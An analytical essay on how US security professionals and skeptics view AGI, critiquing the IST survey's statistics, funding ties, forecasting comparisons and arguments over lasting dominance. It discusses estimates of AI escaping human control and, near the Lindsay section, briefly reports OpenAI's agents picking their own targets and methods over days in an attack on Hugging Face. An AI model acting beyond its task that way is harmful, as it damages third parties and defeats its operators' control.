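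Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's skeptical study of human extinction, also helped write the report on Robot Insurgency. Horowitz, who has warned against concentrating on AGI at the expense of existing AI, joined Mitre and Predd in editing the series on the AGI race. Because the planning is conditional, people who don't expect AGI can work on it with people who do, so the number of people working on AGI is a poor measure of how many expect it.

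### Who pays

Much of the money for this work comes from philanthropists, several of them known for their concern about catastrophic risks. The donors behind the Robot Insurgency report included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. RAND routinely states that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Predd and co-authors also had the report peer reviewed, although the two reviewers they thank were colleagues.

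The statement responds to the charge that donors influence research conclusions, but critics have been at least as concerned about which subjects are studied. In December 2023, the month the initiative began, Politico reported on RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy and its role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. Some critics feared that such funders were drawing Washington's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from the harms of existing AI.

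The ties are closer at the Federation of American Scientists. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, paid for the federation's report *Converging Risks* and helped run the workshops behind it. The federation states that the report's views are those of its authors and not necessarily those of its funder.

Donors can also support people who would have done the same work anyway, so their money does not show that the researchers are insincere or wrong. But projects an institution pays for from its general funds are better evidence of its own priorities. RAND, for example, paid for the Societal Warfare games from its operating income, its investment fund and unrestricted gifts.

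## What surveys of security professionals show

The AI Risk Barometer, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran in 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure how many security professionals expect AGI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of 111 American practitioners and experts, most of whom expected human-level AI by 2032.

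### Who answered

IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and suggestions from earlier participants. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 of them completed the survey, 16 in an interview and the rest online. The survey had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150.

Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President.

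The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI. Ninety-three percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, compared with 35% for defence and 16% each for intelligence and cybersecurity. The survey is therefore a good source on security professionals who already deal with AI, but less so on the many who rarely do.

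Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not break the answers down by role, so readers cannot tell whether diplomats expected AGI later than intelligence officers, or serving officials later than retired ones. Such a breakdown would have been imprecise anyway, since fewer than 20 respondents specialised in intelligence.

### When they expect AGI

The survey described "AGI-like systems" as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such systems would exist. The median year for a 50% chance was 2032. Some 63% of respondents gave 2032 or earlier for a 50% chance, and 80% gave 2035 or earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, gives 2040 as the median year for a 90% chance.

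The median date for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never happen.

Nineteen people, about one in six, gave their three years in an impossible order, such as a 10% year later than their 50% year. The researchers reversed two sets of answers that were exactly backwards and kept only the middle year from the other 17. The 50% figures are therefore more reliable than the ranges around them. Respondents could skip the date questions. Several wrote that AGI was not a useful concept for policy, and if people who thought so left the dates blank, the median would be too early.

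In the written answers, several respondents said their own timelines had shortened, even in recent months. Security analysts seldom say this in public, but these respondents are anonymous, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how many there were or which events changed their minds.

### Loss of control and catastrophe

Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

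IST's staff and publicity overstated this result. The press release says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but 33% was the probability respondents gave for that outcome. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen within ten years, even though someone who puts the chance at 33% thinks it probably won't happen.

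Estimates of catastrophe were much lower. Only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. If a respondent gave loss of control a 33% chance and catastrophe a 3% chance, at most about one loss of control in 11 would lead to catastrophe (0.03 ÷ 0.33 = 0.09). Many respondents probably took loss of control to mean something less dramatic than a machine takeover. One worried about not knowing what people had handed over to AI and which human skills had "atrophied" as a result.

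The Barometer is partly named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Similarly, IST asked respondents how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI, and compared each answer with that person's estimate of the actual risk. According to the survey's foreword, "a majority of respondents" put the risk at or above their own limit.

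That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 34 who put it in the same range or higher are 31% of all respondents, and many of the others declined to name a limit. The 9 whose answers fell in the same range might also think the risk is slightly below their limit. A fairer summary is that those who named a limit were divided, and more of them thought the risk too high than acceptable.

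### Misuse, China and the government's readiness

Respondents worried more about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself. Asked for the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Only 39% chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the same share that chose security weaknesses in AI systems. These answers largely fit the views of the skeptics of 2023 and 2024 who feared human decisions more than machines, even though most respondents expected AGI within a decade.

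Of the respondents, 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% thought it would reduce the risk and 27% were unsure. Most (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. Nearly all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Respondents had little confidence in the government's readiness. They most often cited gaps in the speed of its response to AI threats (59%), its legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and its coordination with private companies (38%). One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Nearly everyone who gave a written answer agreed that the security community underestimates the pace of AI. But IST had asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, a question that invites criticism. Some respondents thought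 their colleagues overestimated current systems instead, or made both mistakes.

In an optional section on cybersecurity, 42 people said how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. Nobody was highly confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system had been set up.

Expecting AGI also did not mean wanting it. IST asked respondents which of four kinds of AI to prioritise, combining high or low autonomy with a general or narrow purpose. Only 10% chose highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, the option closest to AGI.

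### How far the numbers can be trusted

If IST had drawn its respondents at random from a large population, the 95% margin of error would be:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. For a 50% answer from 111 people, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way. It rises to 13 points for the 56 people in the comparison of risks and limits, 15 for the 42 in the cybersecurity section and 20 for the 25 in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Even on this generous assumption, the share who put the risk of catastrophe at or above their limit, 61% in the survey, could be below half in the wider population.

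The sample was not random, and the formula does not cover the resulting error. People who think AI is important are more likely to spend 40 minutes on a survey about it. If the 239 people who were invited but did not take part were half as likely as the respondents to expect AGI by 2032, the share among all 350 invited would be about 41%, not the 63% found among respondents. The invited group came from the networks of an organisation that works on AI risk, so the share in the whole security community could be lower still. The respondents also complained that their colleagues underestimate AI, which suggests that they do not see themselves as typical.

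The survey's funding is another reason for caution. IST ran the project in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and whose lead on AI and national security spoke at the launch. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. A partner's interests could still affect the choice of questions, and many in this survey were about catastrophe and loss of control. Respondents also all saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

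The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs large forecasting panels, advised IST on the questions and supplied two of the report's four authors, including a data analyst. FRI's experience makes the handling of probabilities and dates more credible, but it could not make the sample representative. Even a flawed sample may be better than none, because this group is hard to survey. Bridget Williams, one of the two FRI authors, said at the launch that FRI had found the group very difficult to reach in the past.

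IST began collecting answers soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, when concern about AI and cybersecurity may have been unusually high. It stopped the day before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, so the answers don't reflect that news.

### OpenAI's interviews

In February 2026, before IST's survey began, OpenAI published *AI and International Security*, a paper based on interviews with senior security leaders. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) thank 18 people by name, including Richard Danzig, Michael Horowitz, Jon Finer, former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and RAND's president, Jason Matheny. They also thank scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories and two economists, one of them OpenAI's chief economist.

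The interviewees are eminent, but OpenAI chose them, conducted the interviews and selected the quotations. Pruet and colleagues report themes without counting how many interviewees agreed with each. They also deliberately avoid predicting timelines, so the paper has no date to compare with 2032.

The main theme was uncertainty, and none of the interviewees claimed to know how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said decision-makers did not know whether to believe that AI would wipe out humanity or that it could not even add four-digit numbers. Interviewees often said the decisive factor was whether armed forces could adopt AI. Danzig compared an army that could not adopt it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

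Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, officials have heard about AI's abilities but have not experienced them, so letting them use the technology would help more than another briefing. Cybersecurity specialists' response to Claude Mythos is consistent with this. According to Vinh Nguyen, many dismissed Anthropic's claims until they checked for themselves.

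Pruet and colleagues use submarines to show why defence planners should care about even distant possibilities. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate. The last of the Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, and the nuclear deterrent relies on those submarines being hard to find. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and they acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

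They also argue that much of the debate about when far more capable AI will arrive has narrowed to two years versus ten, both of which are short for a security institution. IST's later results support this for its respondents, 80% of whom chose 2035 or earlier, but FRI's panel shows that it is not true of AI experts generally.

The two studies differ most on the role of AI companies. Pruet and colleagues report that several interviewees wanted closer collaboration with technology companies to build a common understanding. Many of IST's respondents feared that the government depended too heavily on companies whose claims it could not check. A person could hold both views, but people speaking to OpenAI under their own names had more reason to be polite about AI companies than people filling in a confidential survey. The studies are also not fully independent, because Shanahan co-wrote the foreword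 to IST's report as well.

### Do security professionals expect AGI sooner than others?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026, a period that partly overlapped with IST's survey. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. IST's respondents seem to expect AGI 15 to 18 years sooner, but the two surveys asked very different questions.

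| | IST's survey | FRI's panel |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks |
| Limit on cost | None | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| What respondents dated | The arrival of such systems | The year most of the panel will agree that AGI exists |
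| Median date | 2032 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

FRI's higher bar and its requirement for agreement both push the date later. FRI's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance, so an expert who holds all the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.80 × 0.50).

Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift such estimates by a decade or more, and these surveys also define AGI differently. Security professionals may well expect AGI sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do, but comparing the two medians does not show this. The estimates of catastrophe are not comparable either, because IST asked about more than 10 million deaths, while the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population,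 or over 800 million people.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which sounds like a lower bar than IST's. Although two of them work at FRI, they do not compare their results with those of FRI's panel, a comparison that would have made IST's respondents look much more unusual.

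A forecast with a later date is not necessarily more accurate. FRI also asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, using METR's measure. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

### No earlier survey to compare with

FRI asked its panel in 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

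There seems to be no equivalent survey of security professionals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues know of no earlier public data on how the national-security community views these questions, and no earlier poll of international-relations scholars is known to have asked about AGI in comparable terms. In CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 350 people, including specialists in AI, security and law, rated how concentrated AI capabilities and how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, but they did not estimate when AGI would arrive.

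The closest thing to a survey series is the Atlantic Council's annual poll of strategists and foresight practitioners, who forecast the next ten years. *Global Foresight 2025* reported that 58% expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs, up from 51% a year earlier. IFLScience's *450 Experts Predict What the World Will Be Like in 2036* reported that the figure fell to 56% in the next poll and that negative expectations rose by 3 points.

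These changes are small, and the mix of people polled changed too. The 51% comes from the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2034*, which polled 288 people, 60% of them American. The 56% comes from the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, which polled 447 citizens of 72 countries. Even if both samples had been random, a 5-point difference between groups of these sizes could easily be due to chance. Optimism about AI is also a poor measure of views on AGI, because someone who comes to expect AGI sooner may become more hopeful or more afraid.

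In the latest Atlantic Council poll, from November and December 2025, 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036. About six months later, 80% of IST's respondents expected it by 2035. The Atlantic Council's respondents were international, while IST's were all American and almost all already worked on AI, so the 22-point difference could have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

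## Why some analysts still doubt that AGI is near or useful as a concept

Several respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey wrote that AGI was not a useful concept for policy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET, had published the best-known version of this argument in Foreign Affairs in September 2025. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* argues that AGI has no agreed definition, that it is probably not close, and that pursuing it distracts the United States from using the AI it already has. These claims are independent, and the events of 2026 weakened only the one about timing.

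### A goal with no agreed threshold

Horowitz and Kahn argue that if researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, nobody can know when it has been reached, and any policy built around reaching it is dubious. Altman told Trump in January 2025 that AGI would arrive within his term, but by August he was calling it "not a useful concept". Horowitz and Kahn also recall a 2002 joke by the director of MIT's AI laboratory that the true definition of AI was "almost implemented".

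The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In a May 2025 article summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argue that AGI is not an actionable threshold, because AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over many years and not on a sudden breakthrough. On this view, even with a perfect definition of AGI, a government would have no particular reason to act differently the day after a company reached it.

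The results of 2026 did not resolve this objection, because a record score in mathematics does not show which other tasks a system must master to count as AGI. Trump's order to call AI "Super Intelligence" made the terminology even less precise.

The usual reply is that AI's capabilities are real even if the threshold for AGI is vague. Similarly, unrest is no less dangerous because political scientists disagree about how many deaths make it a civil war. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, takes this position in *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, arguing that the shift to agents is enough to justify early action, given their potential effects on jobs and security, even if AGI arrives late.

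In January 2026, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), made a forecast that specified what would count as success without relying on the concept of AGI. He wrote in McGuire, Duffy and colleagues' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that if the trend held, AI would that year complete projects that take a person a week. He started from the estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Three doublings, at one every four months, would raise that to about 40 hours, a working week, within a year. METR's tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so they cannot yet show whether he was right.

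In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman avoid relying on one forecast. They consider separately whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They want policymakers to plan for different combinations of answers.

The lack of a definition is a serious problem for policies that target AGI itself, though not for narrower ones such as a plan to protect hospitals from hostile agents. The U.S.-China commission's proposed programme to "acquire" AGI would need a criterion for success. Inspectors enforcing the worldwide ban that Cass-Beggs and da Mota list among their workshop's recommendations would have to know what to look for. An August paper from CNAS (2026) organises its advice by whether neither, one or both of the United States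 and China have AGI, which is hard to apply if the two governments cannot agree on what having it means.

Horowitz and Kahn are not always careful about the threshold themselves. They describe AGI as a system that can match or exceed human cognition, but they call "superintelligence" unlikely to be imminent. That claim is easier to defend, and an analyst who expects AGI by 2030 could agree with it.

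### Forecasting from the trend

Trent Kannegieter's Lawfare article predates reasoning models, so it does not respond to recent results. Kannegieter was then a manager at a technology company and was about to start law school. The article is still useful because it challenges an inference behind many forecasts, that deep learning (training large neural networks on data) will overcome its remaining problems because it has already overcome so many.

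Kannegieter disputed Aschenbrenner's claim that GPT-4 was about as capable as a clever high-school student. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but it might also make mistakes that hardly any teenager would, such as inventing court cases for a legal brief. If people and models are good at such different things, they do not belong on the same scale, and another jump "of the same size" would not bring models to any particular human level. This objection has held up well, since AI's abilities were still very uneven in 2026.

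His claims about what models could not do, and similar ones by Horowitz and Kahn, have had mixed success.

| Claim | Later evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models cannot reason about new problems (Kannegieter) | Near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier | Much weaker |
| GPT-4 gets at most 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reach five digits (Kannegieter) | Agents can write and run a program to do the calculation | No longer a practical obstacle |
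| Good training text may run out by about 2028 (Kannegieter) | Reasoning models also learn from their own attempts at problems | Weaker |
| Much human expertise is not written down anywhere (Kannegieter) | Models still lack knowledge specific to a workplace | Still strong |
| The best models have the same flaws as in 2022, such as shallow reasoning and poor memory (Horowitz and Kahn) | Strong mathematics, and agents that work for hours | Weaker on reasoning, unresolved on memory |
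| Models invent facts (Kannegieter; Horowitz and Kahn) | High error rates on a test of factual recall | Still strong |

Kannegieter thought unwritten expertise would be an obstacle to AI taking over AI research, as Aschenbrenner expected it to. Much of what experts know has never been recorded, and some of them could not explain it. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that this is less of an obstacle in AI research than Kannegieter expected. But AI research may be unusually easy to automate, because programmers keep detailed records and can quickly see whether their code works. Other kinds of expertise, such as a diplomat's judgment of a foreign minister, are much harder to record or test.

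Unreliability is the flaw that matters most to armed forces. Kannegieter pointed out that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was right 90% of the time. Two years later, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cited results from HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up. Leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, depending on the model and task. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. HalluLens came out in 2025, so newer models may do better, and models that can look things up should make fewer such mistakes. Even so, a model that can solve problems most mathematicians cannot can still get easily checked facts wrong.

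Kannegieter's conclusion that 2027 was doubtful has held up better than most of his evidence. If AGI arrived ten years later, in 2037, that would still be sooner than surveyed AI researchers expected, and it would fit the dates most of the Institute for Security and Technology's respondents gave. He thought the extra decade would matter a great deal for policy. With only three years, governments might feel justified in nationalising AI companies or shutting out foreign researchers, much as fear of communism had been used to justify disastrous policies in the Cold War. With ten more years, they could develop better safeguards and build some trust with their rivals.

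### Prophecy and judgment

Jon Lindsay, a Georgia Tech scholar of technology and war, is the most emphatic of these skeptics. He had already dismissed AGI in 2023, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. In his November 2025 essay for Perry World House, he put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He therefore seems to have held the same view before and after the release of o1, o3 and R1. But by AGI he means a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, which many people would call superintelligence.

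Part of his essay compares the way people talk about AGI to a religious prophecy, in which a godlike machine arrives on a predicted date, saves the faithful and destroys everyone else. People even disagree about who the antichrist is, and the investor Peter Thiel gives the role to those who want to restrain technology. The comparison is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but it does not show that the forecasts are wrong, since people also described nuclear weapons, which were real, in apocalyptic terms.

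Lindsay also accuses AGI's believers of contradicting themselves. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others. It predicts that AI will both determine world order and destabilise it, and that leaders will be unable to trust intelligence reports while machines kill with great precision. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay argues that such stories can justify anything. However, the book's predictions are not strictly contradictory. AI could make missiles more accurate and forged reports more convincing at the same time. A fairer complaint would be that the book predicts so many things that few events could prove it wrong.

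Lindsay's strongest argument is still the one about judgment. Sensors can observe, weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data, but he argues that people must supply the goals and values that guide them all, because computers "don't give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

The mathematical results of 2026 have little bearing on Lindsay's argument, since a machine does not need to care about anything to prove a theorem. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with it. OpenAI's agents chose their own targets and methods over several days, probably without caring about anything, much as a chess program can beat people without caring whether it wins. Lindsay could reply that OpenAI supplied the goal by setting the agents' original task. That may be true, but it did not make the attack any less dangerous to Hugging Face.

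Lindsay may be right that war requires human judgment, but armies can fight without enough of it, even before machines have any judgment of their own. According to Kane and Chaudhry, during the 2026 war with Iran the American command used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. They warn that human review can become a formality at such speeds.

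His estimate of "approximately zero" is also hard to defend unless he is almost certain that his argument is sound. Suppose he is 90% sure of the argument, and would give AGI by 2041 a 40% chance if it were unsound. The overall chance is then 4% (0.10 × 0.40), even if a sound argument would rule AGI out completely. A 4% chance could still justify a modest precaution such as a planning exercise.

Lindsay was more worried about the end of the AI boom. He thought that if investors pulled out of AI, the resulting financial crisis could be worse for global security than an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 investors were still keen and the boom had lasted longer than expected, but it could still end badly.

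### Why capability is not adoption

Horowitz and Kahn expect that AGI's effects would take time even if it arrived tomorrow. They point out that Benjamin Franklin proved in 1752 that lightning was electricity, but Nikola Tesla did not develop alternating current until the late 1880s, and most homes had no power outlets for many years after. Nicholas Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that succeeded because of its manufacturing methods rather than its engines.

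Skeptics also cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production. These figures are less discouraging than they sound, because companies try many cheap experiments with any new technology and need only a few to succeed. Historical examples such as electricity are also imperfect comparisons, because AI already helps to develop its successors.

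CFR's Sebastian Mallaby considered that possibility and was not persuaded. In an interview recorded in June 2026, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he discussed the "singularity delusion", a phrase from a Foreign Affairs article he had written with his colleague Sebastian Elbaum. According to Mallaby, believers in the singularity expect a model that can write all the code for its successor, after which progress becomes too fast for anyone to catch up. Some also expect such a model to work out for itself how a company or an army should use it.

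Mallaby did not think more intelligent models would remove the obstacles inside institutions. A company has to decide whether its customers must agree to the use of their data and who is liable if something goes wrong. Managers will argue about how to use the system and will want to supervise it. The country also needs enough data centres and electricity to run it. A more intelligent model might help with some of this, for example by drafting contracts, but it would still need someone else's permission to see a hospital's records.

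The Pentagon has since provided evidence for both sides. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the department's internal AI platform gained 1.7 million active users in roughly six months, more than 42% of the defence population, and that users had built 100,000 custom agents. A large bureaucracy can evidently adopt AI quickly if it chooses to. But the platform had processed only about 11 million documents, or six or seven per user, so many people may have been using it just as a chatbot.

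AI has come into combat use more slowly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Maven had been in development since 2017 and relied mainly on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI, until it recently added frontier models. Carnegie doubts that the US military can soon transform itself with AI, especially in physical autonomous systems. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a single system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while frontier models change every few months. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline to demonstrate its priority AI projects.

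Even widely used systems may not be reliable. In army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The Pentagon has published no newer figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap has closed. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but his point about reliability supports skeptics of rapid change as much as people who fear it.

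Many people who plan for AGI agree with sceptics that adoption matters. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an essay in RAND's AGI newsletter, Kahl and Mitre describe five AI races between the United States and China, including races to bring AI into national-security organisations and into the economy. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AGI would transform the world overnight, but it is very weak evidence about when a company will build AGI.

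It is also a poor guide to how quickly criminals could use AI, since they do not need a security certificate or their customers' consent. Mallaby was very worried about criminals using AI. He thought Claude Mythos could destabilise the whole internet if it became freely available, and expected a Chinese company to release an open-weight model of similar power fairly soon. He wanted the government to test every frontier model before release, as it does with medicines, and was willing to relax some chip controls if China agreed to help stop such models from spreading. He disagreed with Anthropic about the singularity but shared much of its concern about what its models could already do.

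### Does pursuing AGI slow adoption?

Horowitz and Kahn's article does not measure the cost its title refers to. They concede that investment in research and electricity would speed up both adoption and the arrival of more advanced AI, and that officials should not stop thinking about AGI. They object to pursuing AGI in ways that hold back near-term use of AI. They recommend training officials to use AI, modernising the government's computers and data, and giving university researchers more resources.

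Little of the Pentagon's difficulty with AI seems to come from an obsession with AGI. Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages of engineers and computing power, contracts that leave the department without rights to its own data, and weak testing. In May 2025 the defense secretary cut the staff of the main testing office by roughly half. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, also describes the American military's problem with AI as institutional rather than technological.

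Computing power may involve a more direct trade-off. A company cannot use the same chip to train its next model and serve customers at once, so a national programme to build AGI as fast as possible could leave less capacity for everyone else. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is therefore much stronger against a Manhattan Project than against RAND's kind of planning, which needs hardly any chips.

### What the skeptics have written since

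Horowitz restated his view in a January 2026 CFR collection. He wrote that the world was "unlikely to witness so-called AI superintelligence" that year, again compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, and proposed "adoption" as the AI word of the year. McGuire predicted in the same collection that the argument between enthusiasts and skeptics would end in 2026.

Horowitz has since written mainly about other subjects. In April he and McGuire wrote an article with others for CFR on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. In June he and Vinh Nguyen assessed Trump's memorandum on AI and national security, again for CFR, and in August he wrote about defence production. The titles on his CFR page in late November mention drones, missiles and nuclear threats, but not AGI. Kahn commented in May on the Pentagon's AI contracts, and she and Horowitz wrote about Iran's cheap drones, according to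 CSET.

This may mean only that a war with Iran gave two defence specialists more urgent things to write about. It is weak evidence that they still hold their old view, and even weaker evidence that they have changed it.

Mallaby was firmer in June. When his interviewer suggested that he had been more skeptical in print, he agreed and said he had just been "tactful". But he was speaking more than four months before METR reported that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research. That report addresses the step in his argument where AI helps to build better AI. It does not show that a hospital or an army would adopt the resulting systems any faster.

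## Whether reaching AGI first would bring lasting dominance

Analysts who accept that AGI is coming still disagree about how much it matters who builds it first. A crash programme might be worth heavy costs and even some risk of war if the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent lead, but it would achieve very little if the lead would last only a few months. Many writers call a permanent lead a "decisive strategic advantage", and the argument that AGI would provide one depends on five premises.

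1. AGI takes over AI research and quickly designs much better successors.
2. The leader's head start then grows instead of shrinking.
3. Rivals cannot steal, imitate or independently reproduce the leader's system in time.
4. The leader can turn its technical lead into military or economic power over everyone else.
5. Rivals cannot stop the leader by sabotage or war.

An analyst who gives each of the five premises a 70% chance and treats them as independent should put the chance of lasting dominance at about 17% (0.7⁵). The figure should be somewhat higher because the premises are connected: very fast self-improvement would leave rivals less time to copy or attack the leader. Even a 17% chance of permanent subordination to a rival is large, so a government could think the argument is probably wrong and still spend heavily in case it is right.

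### How long a head start would last

In November 2026, METR found that AI had very roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is some evidence for fast self-improvement. But faster research does not necessarily produce a lasting lead. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and each becomes ten times faster at research on the day it automates its researchers. In the six months before its rival automates, the leader makes as much progress as it would have in five years at the old pace. The rival then speeds up tenfold too, and six months later it reaches the level the leader was at when the rival automated.

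In this example, the rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has become enormous. The size of that gap then matters less than what the leader can do with it in six months. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use that time to hold its rival back or to pull ahead by some means the rival cannot match.

RAND calls the economic form of lasting dominance a "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead in AGI reinforces itself instead of fading. Computing power could make a lead reinforce itself. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Biden, reports in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. If software can do the work of AI researchers, and is equally efficient in both countries, the United States could run about seven times as many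 of these researchers as China.

This advantage would come from having more chips, though, not from reaching AGI first. A Chinese company that reached AGI first with a small share of the world's chips might soon lose its lead to American companies with many more. If an American company got there first, it might keep its lead partly because it already had more chips.

The premise that rivals could not quickly copy AGI is the easiest to attack, because most estimates put the American lead at only a few months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no clear finish line, and that AGI would keep changing in ways competitors "can and will replicate". It adds that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. But four years would be a very long time for a technology that improved itself. The United States also did not try to disarm the Soviet Union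 during those years, so the example does not show what a more aggressive country could have achieved with the same lead.

The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is skeptical "only of the decisive strategic advantage" and not of AI. He wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI. The Lowy Institute comments that nuclear weapons did bring a true revolution in military affairs. But a second country had them within four years, so a technology can transform war without making its inventor dominant for long.

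### From a better model to power

Kahl has probably done the most to challenge the idea of a single race. He and Jim Mitre published *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs in July 2025, and a shorter version lists five contests. The United States and China are competing to innovate, to bring AI into national-security organisations, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. The fifth contest is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards to keep up with each other. Reaching AGI first would directly win only the contest to innovate.

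In his 2026 essay, Kahl predicted an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. He thought President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip, made this division more likely. Kahl was responding to the Trump administration's action plan, "Winning the AI Race", which he thought treated AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

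Kahl's two essays are consistent, so they are not evidence that he changed his mind. He also mostly describes AI as of early 2026. He argues that an edge in one area does not automatically carry over to others, but a believer in AGI could reply that a sufficiently capable system would extend that edge, for example by designing better robots and the factories to make them. His argument is strongest if AGI arrives gradually, because rivals then have time to develop their own strengths.

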